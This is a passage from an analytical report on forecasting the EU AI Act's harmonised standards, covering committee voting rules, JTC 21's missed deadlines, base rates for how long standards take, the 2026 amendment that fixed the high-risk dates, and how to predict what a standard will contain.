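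| Allies joining | Which companies make the goods, earlier requests, statements to parliaments | American threats and offers, the text of any understanding |
| Bargaining with the target | Rounds of trade talks, countermeasures, earlier reversals | What each side would trade, instructions to Chinese buyers |

### How standards committees reach agreement

The main international standards for AI come from a joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Its members are national standards bodies, which send experts to write the drafts. The members comment on each draft, and the experts must address every comment before the text moves on. ISO defines consensus as the absence of sustained opposition, which does not require unanimity.

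The members then vote. A draft passes if at least two-thirds of the votes cast by the committee's participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. If 30 members vote, it takes eight to stop a draft, whereas a single member can do so in the CCW.

JTC 21, a committee of CEN and CENELEC, is writing the European standards for the EU's AI Act. CEN and CENELEC have members from 34 countries, including Britain, Switzerland and Türkiye. *Standard Setting*, published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, describes the usual steps: the European Commission requests a standard, experts draft it, national bodies collect comments in a public enquiry, and the members hold a formal vote before publication. To pass, a draft normally needs support from at least 55% of the members voting, representing at least 65% of the voting countries' population.

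Commission officials attend the meetings but do not write the standard. After publication, they check it against the Act, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. If they approve the standard, they list it in the EU's Official Journal, and companies that follow it can presume they comply with the parts of the Act it covers. Companies may comply in other ways, but they then have to show that they meet the Act's general wording.

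### Official deadlines compared with insiders' forecasts

The Act's strictest rules cover "high-risk" AI, such as systems used in hiring or law enforcement. The Commission asked for standards on ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. The table shows what officials and committee staff predicted at different times.

| Date | Source | Prediction | Result |
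|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Commission's request | All ready by April 2025 | None ready |
| April 2025 | CEN and CENELEC | Ready in 2026 | First published in July 2026 |
| June 2025 | Commission's new request | All ready by 31 August 2025 | None ready |
| September 2025 | JTC 21's secretariat | First ones in the second half of 2026 | Correct |
| October 2025 | Boards of CEN and CENELEC | Key standards available by the last quarter of 2026 | One published by October 2026 |

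The deadline set in June 2025 is the strangest. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) acknowledges that the two bodies had reported significant delays in September 2024. By April 2025 they expected to finish in 2026, according to *EU Commission ready to step in if AI standards delayed* (Kroet, 2025). The Commission still gave them just another ten weeks. Its deadline probably served to fix a legal obligation and keep up the pressure, and nobody should have read it as a prediction.

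The committee's own staff were better forecasters. In their slides in the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), they correctly projected the first standards for the third or fourth quarter of 2026. They also gave August 2026 as the Commission's new deadline, a year later than the date in the decision. They attributed the delays to difficult and novel subject matter, the time needed for consensus, and the many experts who had never drafted a standard. More than 300 experts from 24 countries took part in JTC 21's meeting in May 2025, alongside over 1,000 specialists from national committees, according to CADE's *European experts convene in Stavanger to harmonise AI standards*.

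In October 2025, to speed up the work, the boards asked JTC 21 to form a small group to finish the six most delayed drafts, and allowed it to skip the formal vote if the enquiry went well. Comments from the enquiry would then have to wait for the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The boards had also postponed new projects unconnected to the Commission's request (European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11* (2025)). Several committee members warned that the faster procedure could undermine consensus (CMS's *Speed vs Safety* (2025)).

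The date a standard is finished depends on which step counts as finishing it. The first standard, EN 18286, covers AI providers' internal procedures for ensuring quality. It went out for comment in October 2025, and its formal vote closed on 11 June 2026, according to CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), so the committee does not seem to have used the shortcut of skipping that vote. CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July and announced its publication on 30 July in CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). It gained legal effect only on 14 October, after the Commission listed it (Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*). A forecast that it would be "ready by the end of September" would have been correct if "ready" meant published, but wrong if it meant legally in effect.

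### How long do standards take?

EU standards take six years on average, and in October 2026 the Commission proposed changes intended to cut this to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). ISO says its standards usually take about three years from proposal to publication.

The closest comparison is the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products. The European Commission requested standards for it on 3 February 2025 (*Commission Implementing Decision of 3.2.2025 on a standardisation request*, 2025), and the first one appeared on 18 November 2026 (European Commission, *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*).

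| Case | Months |
|---|---|
| Average EU standard | 72 |
| Commission's proposed average | 48 |
| Typical ISO standard | about 36 |
| First Cyber Resilience Act standard, from request to publication | 21.5 |
| First AI Act standard, from request to publication | 38 |
| First AI Act standard, from request to legal effect | 41 |
| **Original schedule for all the AI Act standards** | **23** |
| **Revised schedule for all of them** | **27** |

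The original schedule allowed about a third of the average time, so the base rate alone was reason to expect the committee to miss it. The Cyber Resilience Act shows that 23 months can be enough for one standard, but the AI schedule required every standard to be ready on time. If each of ten standards has an independent 80% chance of being ready by a given date, at least one is almost certain to be ready, but the chance that all ten will be is 0.8^10, or about 11%. Delays in real committees often have a common cause, which makes 11% too low, but the gap between the two chances remains large.

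To estimate the chance of meeting a deadline, a forecaster needs the share of past standards that were ready within that time. An average is less useful because a few very slow projects can raise it a lot, and if it covers only finished standards, it leaves out those that committees abandoned. The average also depends on whether the count starts at the Commission's request, at the first draft or when the committee registers the project, which may partly explain why the ISO and EU figures differ.

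If the remaining AI standards take the average six years from the May 2023 request, they will arrive in May 2029, or in May 2027 if they take four. The first standard gives a more specific guide. It took 12 months from the start of its enquiry to legal effect. At that pace, a draft would have to enter its enquiry by about the beginning of December 2026 to have legal effect by 2 December 2027. One case is a small sample, and skipping the formal vote could save some time, but a forecaster can check which drafts have reached the enquiry stage instead of relying on the official schedule.

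### Changing the law's timetable

Most of the EU's rules for high-risk AI were due to apply on 2 August 2026. In October 2025, Commission officials told EU lawmakers that the technical standards would not be ready by then and that the Commission lacked the time and resources to write mandatory specifications instead (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU Commission not considering mandatory requirements despite AI standards delays*). The EU could then either postpone the rules or apply them without the standards.

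On 19 November the Commission proposed a flexible delay. The rules would apply some time after it confirmed that standards or other support were available, but no later than 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. In the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025), the Commission explained that the original timetable had not allowed enough time. It also promised guidelines if the standards were still missing.

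Governments and the European Parliament rejected the flexible part of the Commission's proposal and fixed the dates, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). These dates are the two that the Commission had proposed as its latest limits, as the timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) shows. A forecaster who predicted them in November 2025 would have been right about when the rules would apply but wrong about how the law would set the dates. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

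Predicting when the high-risk rules would start therefore required two forecasts, one about a technical committee and one about politicians. Base rates were enough to show that the committee would finish the standards late. The politicians' decision was an ordinary negotiation over an EU law, the kind on which researchers have tested bargaining models most thoroughly. These models place possible outcomes on a scale, which is easier to do with a date in months than with the wording of a treaty.

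### Predicting what a standard will require

Existing texts are the best starting point for forecasting what a standard will contain. The draft of EN 18286 included tables comparing its clauses with ISO 9001, a general standard on quality management, and with ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard on managing AI. But it was never safe to predict that the European standards would copy the international texts. In its 2025 request, the Commission told CEN and CENELEC not to base their standards on ISO or IEC ones unless these fitted the Act's aims and definitions. JTC 21 had already refused to develop two key standards jointly with ISO and IEC, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 5* (2024).

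Claims of influence are also hard to score. In November 2026, a Chinese standards official said that EU bodies had adopted an international data quality standard whose development China had led, according to The Beijing News (2026). He called the standard an important technical reference for checking whether AI complies with EU rules. That description could apply to anything from a required method to a document that is only cited.

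A better question would be whether a particular clause will change. In the October 2025 draft of EN 18286, the annex on consulting people about their fundamental rights was "informative", so companies do not have to follow it. A forecaster could have given a probability that the final version would make it compulsory, and anyone with both texts could have checked the result. Comparing drafts with final versions across many standards would give a base rate for such changes and show how much enquiries usually alter drafts.

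Before the enquiry, outsiders have much less information. The Commission's request, the membership and the stages of the procedure are public, but the projects are confidential, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 10* (2025). To run a bargaining model, an analyst would need to know which national bodies and companies had objected to which clauses. On 27 November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026)). Until it does, experts inside the committee will have a large advantage in predicting what the standards will say, and many of them work for organisations with an interest in the result.
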